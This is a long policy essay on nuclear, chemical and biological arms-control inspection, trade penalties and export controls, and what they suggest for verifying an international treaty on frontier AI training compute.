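The new war began on 28 February 2026, two days after American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva, with Grossi advising on verification. It killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and damaged more nuclear sites. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes how the agency used commercial satellite images to follow the damage.

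The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% when the first attacks began in June 2025. This contains roughly 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the amount the agency considers enough that a country might be able to make a bomb. Inspectors should check such material every month, but have not seen it since June 2025. In early 2026 the agency noticed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of it. The agency does not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit on the day the first attacks began.

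Iran told the agency in November 2026 that it could not discuss new inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). At the Board that month, Iran's ambassador argued that holding his country responsible for the break in monitoring would be blaming the victim (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). The United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said no technical obstacle remained (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter.

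Grossi says nothing allows Iran to suspend its safeguards agreement. The agency counted 13 declared facilities that the 2025 strikes had not touched, so bomb damage cannot explain Iran's refusal to open all of them. Iran's fear is easier to understand, because a report to the Board on where the uranium is may also help the countries that want to bomb it. Iran has asked the agency to protect its information. Governments could have the same worry about showing foreign inspectors their largest AI data centres.

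Iran was still a party to the NPT on 5 December 2026. Members of its parliament submitted a withdrawal bill in September, and by late November they had drafted several bills and were waiting for the leadership to decide, according to RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО* (2026). If Iran gave notice of withdrawal under article X, the legal basis for inspecting its whole nuclear programme would probably end three months later. The restored UN resolutions would still bind it, if they are in force.

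### India, Pakistan and Israel

Israel had probably built its first nuclear weapons by 1967 and has never confirmed that it has any. India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The IAEA could not report either state for breaching the NPT because neither had joined it, and the Security Council took no action against India.

In 1981, after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor, the UN Security Council called on Israel to put its nuclear facilities under safeguards. Israel did not, and the Council took no further action. In May 1998 India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons. The Council condemned the tests and urged both countries to stop their weapons programmes and join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it imposed no sanctions. The United States imposed its own, then lifted most of them in 2001, when it needed Pakistan's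 help in Afghanistan. In 2025 India had an estimated 180 warheads, Pakistan 170 and Israel 90.

The main penalty for staying outside was commercial. Countries that export nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in response to India's 1974 test. From 1992, the group's guidelines required a buyer without recognised nuclear-weapon status to accept inspection of all its nuclear material. India could therefore import almost no reactors or fuel, and by the 2000s it was short of uranium.

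The United States wanted closer relations with India and persuaded the group to exempt it from the rule. The group's 45 members, who decide by consensus, agreed on 6 September 2008. In return India separated its civil and military programmes, placed 14 of its 22 reactors under safeguards and repeated its promise not to test. It kept its weapons and the other eight reactors outside inspection.

Supporters of the exemption said that inspectors would see more of India's programme than before, and that decades of exclusion had not disarmed it. Critics answered that India now had the trade that other countries had given up nuclear weapons to get, and that imported fuel for civil reactors would free its own uranium for bombs. Both sides were right about the facts, but the exemption clearly weakened the main penalty for staying out of the treaty. A country's value to the United States mattered more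 than its position on the treaty. Pakistan, which had also stayed out, asked for similar treatment and did not get it, although China sold it reactors anyway.

### The five recognised nuclear powers and the 2026 Review Conference

The five nuclear-weapon states can lawfully keep their bombs and can veto action against themselves, so their promise in article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to negotiate towards disarmament has proved almost impossible to enforce. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, tried to sue all nine nuclear-armed states. Only the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan had accepted the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in advance, so only their cases went ahead. In 2016 the Court dismissed all three, the British one on the president's casting vote, without deciding whether any state had broken a duty to disarm.

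The other forum for complaints is the Review Conference, where the parties normally meet every five years. It decides by consensus, and the meeting that ended in New York on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to fail. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, trace the failure mainly to a sentence saying that Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire" nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on criticism of Iran. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the drafters had removed a condemnation of the attacks on its facilities. The conference president saw no consensus and did not put the text forward.

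The draft had already lost much of its content. The five nuclear-weapon states disagreed about one another's arsenals but worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. A paragraph on North Korea's weapons was also cut, apparently because Russia objected. The United States then proposed keeping at least the part on improving future reviews, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

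Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, pointed out in the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) that the failure did not change anyone's legal duties. But she also warned the nuclear-weapon states not to assume that others will keep their side of the bargain indefinitely. The next conference is in 2031.

### How much inspection has achieved

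In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory. Of the 186 NPT parties that promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, counting North Korea, only North Korea is known to have built one.

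That record makes the treaty look somewhat more effective than it was, because most of those countries never tried to build a bomb. Inspection alone stopped none of the parties that seriously tried. War ended Iraq's programme, Israeli bombs destroyed Syria's reactor, and Libya gave up its centrifuges in 2003 after secret talks with the United States and the United Kingdom. Inspectors did catch North Korea's false declaration within months of arriving, but enforcement failed, and better measurements would not have changed China's vote.

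Scholars disagree about what kept other states from building nuclear weapons. Gene Gerzhoy's 2015 study attributes West Germany's restraint mainly to its alliance with the United States, which protected the country and threatened to stop if it pursued its own bomb. American pressure also made South Korea cancel its purchase of a French plutonium plant in 1976. Nicholas Miller argued in 2014 that the threat of American sanctions had deterred many countries that depended on the United States. In his view, sanctions look ineffective because governments impose them mainly on the few states that the threat did not deter.

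A 2016 statistical study by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found that members of the NPT were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after it tried to allow for states with little interest in them being more likely to join. This is evidence for the treaty as a whole, including its trade benefits and the stigma of breaking it, so it does not show how much inspectors contributed. Inspectors probably matter most as a source of evidence, which allies need if they want to apply pressure and which can reassure neighbours tempted to build a bomb.

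The explanation based on alliances is discouraging for AI. Washington could press West Germany and South Korea because both relied on American soldiers, but no country has comparable power over the United States or China. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They expect no similar agreement on AI until the major powers see a shared benefit in restraint.

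## Treaties that inspect private firms or penalise outsiders

Private companies build nearly all frontier AI, so the chemical industry may be a better precedent for inspecting it than nuclear power. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, international inspectors visit private factories around the world to check that nobody is making chemical weapons there. Unlike the NPT, the convention has the same rules for every party, including the five permanent members of the Security Council. It has 193 parties, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside it.

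### Criminal law and routine factory visits

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention obliges each party to forbid people and companies on its territory to do anything the convention forbids to a state, and to punish violations as crimes. The law must also cover the party's nationals abroad. Australia's implementing act (Australian Government, 1994) makes it an offence to produce listed chemicals except as a permit allows, to interfere with monitoring equipment or to make false statements. An AI treaty could require parties to criminalise unlicensed training runs in the same way. Some might be slow to do so, since dozens of parties to the chemical convention still have incomplete laws almost thirty years after it took effect.

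The convention sorts dangerous chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin, which have hardly any peaceful use. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which is used to make both ink and mustard gas, and Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a First World War weapon that factories now use to make plastics. Companies that handle more than set amounts of these chemicals must report to a national authority, which declares their plants to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The authority also declares many plants that make other organic chemicals and could switch to making weapons.

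India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention receives at least 24 hours' notice of an inspection at a Schedule 1 plant, 48 hours at a Schedule 2 plant and 120 hours at other plants. Inspectors compare the plant with its declaration and check that it is not making Schedule 1 chemicals. Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year, with about 5,000 sites eligible. At that rate, the average site was inspected about once every 20 years, though riskier sites were inspected more often.

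AI inspectors would have far fewer sites to cover than chemical inspectors do. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expects governance of frontier AI to focus on five to ten of the biggest companies. But a chemical inspector can test a sample for sarin and get a fairly clear answer, while no comparable test shows whether a model is dangerous.

### The timetable of a challenge inspection

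Routine visits cover only declared plants. A party that suspects another of hiding something can request a challenge inspection anywhere in that country, including at a military base, and the convention gives the accused state no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can cancel the inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope, but only if 31 members vote to do so within 12 hours. A single ally therefore cannot block an inspection the way a permanent member of the Security Council can veto a resolution.

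The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* reprints the detailed rules. The times below run from the inspectors' arrival at the airport or other point of entry.

| Deadline | What must happen |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The OPCW tells the state which site the inspectors will visit |
| 12 hours after arrival | The state starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
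| 24 hours | If the state rejects the requested boundary, it proposes another that encloses it |
| 36 hours | The state has brought the inspectors to the edge of the site |
| 108 hours | The state gives them access to the area in the request |

A state that received the minimum notice and used all the time allowed could keep inspectors out of the buildings for five days. Meanwhile, they can search departing vehicles, within limits, and take samples around the boundary. These rules work reasonably well for chemical weapons, because residues can remain in soil and pipes for a long time. A company couldn't secretly remove tens of thousands of AI chips from a data centre in five days, but it could delete the records of a training run or send the model elsewhere over a network.

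The state can also insist on managed access, as under the nuclear Additional Protocol. It may, for example, log off computers or let inspectors enter only a share of the rooms, which the inspectors choose. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it hides is unrelated to the suspected violation. Logging off computers would hinder inspectors more at an AI laboratory, where the computers would be the main thing to inspect, than at a chemical plant, where they can still take samples.

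### A power that nobody has used

As of July 2025, no party had requested a challenge inspection, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). In March 2026 France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom made a formal request for clarification, which is a milder procedure. The OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) records that Russia replied eight days later. The five governments had accused Russia in February of killing the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a frog toxin, so the request probably concerned his death.

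Governments have often suspected violations. The United States, for example, repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention but never asked for an inspection. A request can expose the requesting state's intelligence sources, embarrass it if inspectors find nothing, and provoke a request in return. OPCW staff have no power to start an investigation themselves, as the organisation's head reminded members in a speech published by the OPCW (2025).

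*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that after the chemical attack in Douma in April 2018, the American-led coalition should have requested a challenge inspection instead of bombing Syrian sites. Syria might well have obstructed the inspectors, but the obstruction would have given other governments better evidence than an intelligence assessment they could not see.

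States have found other ways to send investigators beyond declared factories. The OPCW has carried out special missions in countries including Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The threat of a challenge inspection may also have deterred some violations, though nobody can measure that. But governments haven't requested one in 28 years, and doing so has probably become harder because any request would now look like an extraordinary accusation. Practical preparations were also incomplete in May 2025, when 51 parties had still not named the entry points that inspectors should use.

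The inspectorate also depends on its members' money. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its full contribution. The OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, said operational work would pause in December. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) adds that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. An AI inspectorate could face the same problem if much of its budget came from the United States, which would also be the country with the most to inspect.

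### How American law narrows inspectors' access

The convention lets a state take account of its constitutional rules on property and searches when it grants inspectors access. The US Constitution protects companies as well as individuals from unreasonable searches, so when the Senate approved the convention in 1997, it required the government to get a warrant whenever an owner refused to admit inspectors. Congress wrote this requirement into the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998.

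For a routine inspection, the government can get an administrative warrant, which normally requires it to show that it chose the plant under a neutral and lawful inspection scheme. A challenge inspection needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause, so the judge would have to see evidence of a likely violation at that particular place. The best evidence might be secret intelligence belonging to the foreign government that requested the inspection. If the judge refused the warrant, the other government's suspicion could remain unresolved even though the United States had followed its own Constitution.

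The 1998 act restricts inspections more than the Constitution requires. Section 307 lets the president deny a request to inspect any American facility if the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests. The convention allows a state to manage inspectors' access to protect national security, but not to refuse the inspection altogether. A president who used section 307 would probably put the United States in breach of the treaty while acting lawfully at home. The act also forbids sending samples collected in the United States to foreign laboratories, which makes it harder for other countries to trust the results.

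Congress could easily put similar exceptions in a law implementing an AI treaty. A president could then refuse an inspection of a commercial data centre because the Pentagon rented part of it. Nearly all of the largest developers have military or intelligence customers. The treaty could expressly bar refusals on national security grounds, but the Senate might then reject it.

### *Bond v. United States*

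The US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention reached the Supreme Court after federal prosecutors used it to charge Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania. Bond had learned that her husband had fathered a child with her friend. She took an arsenic-based chemical from her employer, bought another chemical online, and spread them on the friend's car, mailbox and doorknob at least 24 times. The friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb. A judge sentenced Bond to six years in prison.

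In 2014 all nine justices agreed that the conviction could not stand. Six of them interpreted the statute narrowly, because US states normally deal with local crimes and the majority would not assume that Congress had meant to take over such cases without a clear statement in the law. The other three thought that the statute covered Bond's conduct and was unconstitutional when applied to it. The majority left in place a 1920 precedent, *Missouri v. Holland*, which allows Congress to implement a valid treaty through laws it might otherwise lack the power to pass.

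*Bond* would probably do little to protect a frontier developer. Training a model that people buy across the country and abroad is interstate and foreign commerce, which Congress can regulate without a treaty. The ruling mainly shows that legislators should define the conduct they mean to punish. A broad offence of "developing dangerous AI" might fail against a student with a laptop, but a statute that named a compute threshold would be much less likely to fail. For large developers, the warrant requirement and the president's power to refuse inspections are more serious limits.

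### The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans an entire class of weapons but created no organisation to check compliance. Parties exchange information voluntarily, and a few staff in Geneva support their meetings. A state that suspects a violation can call for consultations or complain to the Security Council. Russia did both in 2022 over American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, but only China joined it in voting for the investigation it wanted.

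The Soviet Union helped draft the convention, then secretly ran a biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Governments began negotiating a system of declarations and visits in 1995. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch a determined cheater but would expose the secrets of biodefence laboratories and drug companies.

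Both objections would come up again in negotiations over AI. A small biological laboratory can make vaccines one month and weapons the next, and a server can switch tasks even faster. Chemical companies have accepted inspections with managed access for decades, which weakens the argument about secrets. The argument about cheaters is easier to answer for frontier training than for biology, because frontier training for now needs large buildings and a lot of electricity.

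### Trade penalties for staying outside

Inspections require the host's consent, but other states can restrict trade without it. To encourage membership, the Chemical Weapons Convention has barred its parties since 2000 from buying Schedule 2 chemicals from non-parties or selling to them. During the US Senate's ratification debate, the American chemical industry's trade association warned that staying out could put up to $600 million of yearly sales at risk. The Senate approved the treaty 74 to 26, five days before it took effect. The warning probably helped, although the United States had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons and so gave up little by joining.

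The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has the best-known penalty on countries outside a treaty. Its parties had to ban imports of the main controlled substances from non-parties starting in 1990, and exports to them starting in 1993. They also stopped importing products from them that contained the substances, such as refrigerators. Each party's customs service enforces the bans. A non-party could avoid them by showing that it met the protocol's limits.

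An outsider therefore lost a supply of chemicals and a market for its goods. This mattered to South Korea, which exported electronics and household appliances and joined in 1992, the year before the product ban began. By 2009 every UN member had joined. The economist Scott Barrett credits the trade restrictions with much of this success, because governments knew that staying out would be costly once their main trading partners had joined.

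But the parties had also created a fund in 1990 to help developing countries pay for substitutes, and China and India joined the treaty over the next two years. Companies in rich countries had begun to develop replacement chemicals, and American producers wanted foreign competitors to face the same restrictions (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023, *International Governance of Civilian AI*). Because the trade ban worked alongside these incentives, nobody can say how many countries would have joined because of the ban alone. The United States, the largest producer, was also already a party when the ban began.

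### Aviation audits with national bans behind them

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets safety standards for air travel. Since 1999 its auditors have regularly examined whether governments supervise their airlines properly. They can publish a "significant safety concern" about a country, but they cannot ground its planes.

Other governments penalise countries that fall short of the standards set by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, a state may refuse to recognise another state's aircraft and crew licences if they don't meet ICAO's minimum standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses foreign regulators itself and can bar a country's airlines from adding American routes, or from flying to the United States at all. The European Union publishes a list of airlines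 that it bans from its airspace.

Thailand shows how the two parts work together. After ICAO found serious problems in Thailand in 2015, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the FAA lowered the country's safety rating later that year. Thailand replaced its regulator and made its airlines requalify for their operating certificates. ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017, but the FAA did not restore Thailand's top rating until 2025. The timing is good evidence that the pressure changed the Thai government's conduct, especially because the country had so much tourism to lose.

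Evidence for the whole system is weaker. Trager and colleagues cite a fall in civil aviation accidents from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, despite a many-thousandfold increase in passengers. Better engines, navigation and weather forecasts must explain a large part of the fall, and the audits began only near the end of the period. Some governments are willing to comply but fail audits because they lack money and experts. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, ICAO and several countries sent specialists to help fix the problem.

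### The Financial Action Task Force's lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created in 1989 to fight money laundering, is not based on a treaty. Its roughly 40 members write standards for the whole world. Together with regional partner bodies, it assesses countries' laws and how well they work, including in countries that had no say in the standards. It can put countries with serious weaknesses on a "grey list" while they carry out an agreed plan. It asks governments to apply extra checks or stronger countermeasures to countries on its "black list", which in recent years has consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

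Much of the pressure on grey-listed countries comes from banks. A bank in London may ask more questions about a payment from one of these countries, charge more for it or drop the customer. A 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper estimated that grey-listing reduced foreign capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of a country's economic output. This is a large effect, but listed countries often have other problems that might also discourage investors.

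Pakistan spent four years on the grey list and completed 34 required actions before the FATF removed it in 2022. The political scientist Julia Morse has found that listed countries were quicker to make terrorist financing a crime. Trager and colleagues report that the share of countries complying with the FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. The lists have clearly changed laws, but their effect on crime is less clear, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that trends in money laundering itself are hard to measure. North Korea, which has little legitimate banking to lose, has hardly responded to being listed.

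### Certifying states for AI

Trager and colleagues propose applying this approach to AI through an International AI Organization that would certify states instead of companies. To earn a certificate, a state would need adequate rules for civilian frontier AI and a regulator able to enforce them. The system would not cover military AI.

In one version, a state would have to license models trained with more than about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. The compute figure is only an example from 2023 and would now cover many models well behind the frontier. Domestic regulators would inspect the companies, so foreign officials would not need to see the most sensitive training methods. Smaller states could ask the organisation to do the monitoring for them.

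Members would enforce the certificates through trade. They would refuse AI products from uncertified states, including goods whose supply chains relied on such AI, and could refuse to sell those states chips. This resembles the EU's conditions for access to its market, except that a developer's access would depend on its home government's certificate as well as its own conduct.

Members might not enforce the bans when doing so became expensive. To prevent this, the proposal could make enforcement a condition of each state's own certificate. If Brazil lost its certificate and Japan kept buying Brazilian AI, Japan could lose its certificate too, which would give it a strong reason to apply the ban. Trager and colleagues admit that this rule could unravel if an important market left. Japan might give up Brazilian AI to stay certified, but if the United States left, Japan would probably prefer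 to weaken the rule or leave as well.

### A home state that makes the models and designs the chips

The table applies the two penalties to three places that might refuse certification.

| Uncertified state | Effect of refusing it chips | Effect of refusing its AI |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Severe, because it imports its advanced chips | Moderate, mostly through lost data-centre business |
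| China | Limited as a new threat, because it already faces American restrictions and makes some chips itself | Lost sales, but users abroad could still download its open models |
| United States | Severe only if Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands took part | Large lost sales, but members would also lose most of the leading models |

The United States designs most of the world's leading AI chips, but it depends on Taiwan to make them, on South Korea for much of their memory and on the Netherlands for the most advanced chip-making machines. Belfield notes that many steps in this supply chain are each carried out by only one to three companies worldwide, whereas each type of export-controlled nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers. In theory, a few governments could therefore seriously harm the United States by refusing to sell to it.

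In practice they would be very unlikely to try. Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military protection, and Dutch chip-making machines contain American parts. The United States could retaliate by cutting off chip designs and design software. That would hurt the members before any shortage slowed American training, because American companies already own so many chips.

An import ban would also be expensive for the countries imposing it. Their businesses would have to stop using OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models while American competitors kept using them. The countries would also have to find out whether American AI had helped make an imported car or computer program, which may be impossible now that AI writes so much software. A narrower ban on selling access to uncertified models would be easier to enforce, and might persuade American companies to lobby for certification if the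 EU, Japan, India and other large markets acted together.

Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would deny advanced chips to states without certified regulation of frontier AI. Because the United States would be a supplier, the agreement would have force over countries that import chips, but little over the United States unless it wanted to be bound.

### What world trade rules allow

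Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) generally may not ban imports or exports, or treat one member's goods worse than another's. Trager and colleagues argue that certification could fit within the exceptions to these rules. A state may restrict trade when necessary to protect life or health, provided it does not discriminate arbitrarily or use safety as a disguise for protectionism. Judges consider how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it, how much it restricts trade, and whether a milder measure would work. International safety standards would make the restrictions easier to defend.

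A dispute about shrimp supports their argument but also exposes a weakness in it. In the 1990s the United States banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. The WTO's Appellate Body accepted in 1998 that a state could, in principle, make imports depend on the exporting country's conservation policy. But it ruled against the way the United States applied its law, partly because the ban covered even shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if they came from an uncertified country. The United States then allowed such shipments, and the Appellate Body upheld the revised system in 2001.

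The organisation proposed for AI would make the same mistake if it banned a careful laboratory's model only because the laboratory's home state lacked a certificate. Members could fix this by letting the laboratory prove its safety separately. That would make the ban easier to defend at the WTO but put less pressure on that state's government.

States could also invoke the WTO's exception for essential security interests. In 2019 a WTO panel held that judges may review how a state uses this exception, and in 2022 another panel rejected the United States' use of it to defend steel tariffs because it found no war or comparable emergency. A government that banned a foreign model over future risks might lose for the same reason. Bans ordered by the Security Council would be easier to defend, because the exception expressly covers actions taken to meet duties under the UN Charter.

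Losing a WTO dispute might not matter much at present. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked appointments to it, so a losing state can file an appeal that nobody will decide, unless it has agreed to an alternative arrangement. WTO law would therefore do little to stop a large country from using certification to protect its own companies, or to protect a smaller country from American retaliation.

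### Chip export controls as they work now

The United States already refuses chips to some countries without a treaty or a certifying body. In October 2022 its Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. The controls also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, so a factory in Taiwan may need American permission to supply a Chinese customer. The Netherlands and Japan have added their own restrictions on chip-making equipment.

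Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, quotes Belfield's description of the controls as the start of a "de facto non-proliferation regime" for advanced chips. Like the nuclear suppliers' rules, the controls limit what outsiders can buy, but they do not reward good regulation. China could adopt the strictest AI safety law in the world and still be unable to buy the best American chips. The US government can also change the controls on its own. In January 2026 it began case-by-case reviews of applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to Chinese customers, after President Trump had said the government would take 25% of the sales.

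Smuggling weakens the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips into China in 2024. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people connected to the server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders, with diverting servers to China through a company in South-East Asia. They allege that this company bought about $2.5 billion of servers and that the group set up dummy machines to fool auditors. No court has tested these claims yet, but their scale suggests that checking paperwork and visiting warehouses will not always be enough to catch smuggling.

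Ansari explains that export controls work only if officials can tell who uses a chip after its sale, detect resale through other countries and prevent restricted customers from renting equivalent computing power online, but the controls provide no means of doing any of this. Members of a certification system would have the same difficulty, since an uncertified state could buy through a certified one. Export controls have still made large purchases slower and more expensive for Chinese companies. They have also given China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, and the more it succeeds, the less influence members of any future agreement can gain by offering or refusing it foreign chips.

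## Proposed AI treaties: what would be checked and what would happen to states that refuse

Export controls only restrict who can buy advanced chips. A treaty on frontier AI would also have to restrict what the owners do with them, and it would need a way to check compliance. Most proposals start with the hardware because a large training run needs thousands of chips and the electricity to power them, which are harder to hide than a training method that fits on a memory stick.

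### The size of a large training run

Suppose a treaty requires permission for any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Nvidia's H100 chip, which went on sale in 2022, can carry out about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so 40% of that speed is a realistic average. The calculation is:

chips = total operations ÷ (operations per second × utilisation × seconds)

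Finishing the run in 100 days takes about 29,000 chips. Each chip uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the server and the cooling, so the run draws about 40 megawatts, about as much as 34,000 American homes use.

| Size of run | H100 chips needed for 100 days | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
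| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 290,000 | 400 megawatts |

A treaty with a low limit needs much more intrusive inspection than one with a high limit. A building that draws 0.4 megawatts could be mistaken for an ordinary office block, while one that draws 40 megawatts is hard to hide from a satellite or an electricity company.

What a rule measures also affects which clusters it covers. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on clusters capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. The 29,000 chips reach only 2.9 × 10<sup>19</sup>, so that requirement alone would not have covered them. The order separately required companies to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but Ansari points out that the United States, the EU and the United Kingdom have not set up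 any independent technical means of verifying such figures.

Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, compare their serial numbers with a register, read the electricity meter and examine the records of each job. They could then try to account for all the computing the chips could have done, as nuclear inspectors account for plutonium. A company with 30,000 H100s can perform about 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations a year at 40% utilisation. If its declared jobs add up to 2.6 × 10<sup>26</sup>, the unexplained 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations would be enough for a forbidden training run.

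But unused computing time leaves nothing to count, unlike unused plutonium, which is still in the store. The company could truthfully answer that its chips stood idle for almost four months. Electricity records would help test that answer, because idle chips use far less power.

### Runs and models that inspectors could miss

A developer could divide a training run among several sites, each too small to attract attention. This used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange huge amounts of data. Newer methods need much less communication, and Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Frontier models are far larger, so this doesn't show that a frontier run could be divided the same way, but treaty drafters should not assume that such a run will stay impossible.

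Developers can also improve a model without one enormous training run. They can fine-tune an existing model, train a new one on a stronger model's answers, or enlarge a model after its initial training. They can also have a finished model use more computing to produce each answer. A treaty that counted only the computing used in initial training would miss all of these methods.

Copying is a harder problem. A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and anyone who has the file can copy it and leave the original in place. By 2025 the Hugging Face website hosted more than two million public models, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). Inspectors could not recall the copies on private computers.

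A safety test before release would not be enough either, because a model's safety training can be undone afterward. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers did this to a commercial model with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. They used OpenAI's own customization service, so keeping the weights secret does not fully prevent this. Inspectors who arrive after a dangerous model has spread can establish who broke the treaty, but they can't reverse the spread.

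### How cheaper training erodes a fixed limit

Better training methods let developers get the same performance from less compute. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that pace, matching a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take an eighth of the compute after two years, or about 3,600 H100s for 100 days. After four years it would take about 450 H100s for the same time. The estimate covers 2012 to 2023 and is quite uncertain, and progress may well be faster now that AI does some of the research.

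*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving regulators the power to change the limit quickly. An expert panel would lower it whenever a new model used less compute to match an older model's results on broad tests. The paper opposes using those tests as the limit itself, because nobody can test for unforeseen dangers.

Lowering the limit is sensible, but a treaty body would find it politically difficult. Each reduction could make an existing business illegal, and governments would argue about which tests to use. A lower limit would also bring more buildings under inspection. By the time it had fallen to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, inspectors would be looking for clusters of a few hundred chips.

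### How ready the checking methods are

Ansari reviewed 20 ways of monitoring or restricting AI hardware and rated how close each was to use. The table gives the ratings for the methods that matter most to a treaty.

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centres | Usable now | Inspectors cannot be there all the time |
| Cloud companies' billing records | Usable now | They leave out chips that a developer owns |
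| Electricity monitoring | Usable now for rough detection | Climate models and other scientific work can look similar |
| Software that recognises AI training | Usable now if the operator cooperates | Nobody has properly tested it against deliberate disguise |
| Chip register | Near-term | Smuggled chips may drop out of the record |
| Checks on a chip's location | Near-term | Special equipment might fool them |
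| Proof of how a model was trained | Needs research | The protocols are at an early stage |
| Counters and off-switches built into chips | Needs research | Years to design, and older chips lack them |
| Several governments' approval for each run | Speculative | No prototype exists |

Some near-term methods would be cheap. To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a coded question and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a reply within two thousandths proves the chip is no more than 300 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The network would show that a chip registered in Singapore had moved to another continent, but not what the chip was doing.

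Proof of training would answer that question. The developer would regularly save a copy of the partly trained model and a record of the data used so far. Inspectors could choose one part of the training run, repeat it from the saved copy and check whether the result matched the next saved copy. They would need a computer both sides trusted, since the developer would not want to hand over the model and the inspectors would not want to rely on the developer's machines.

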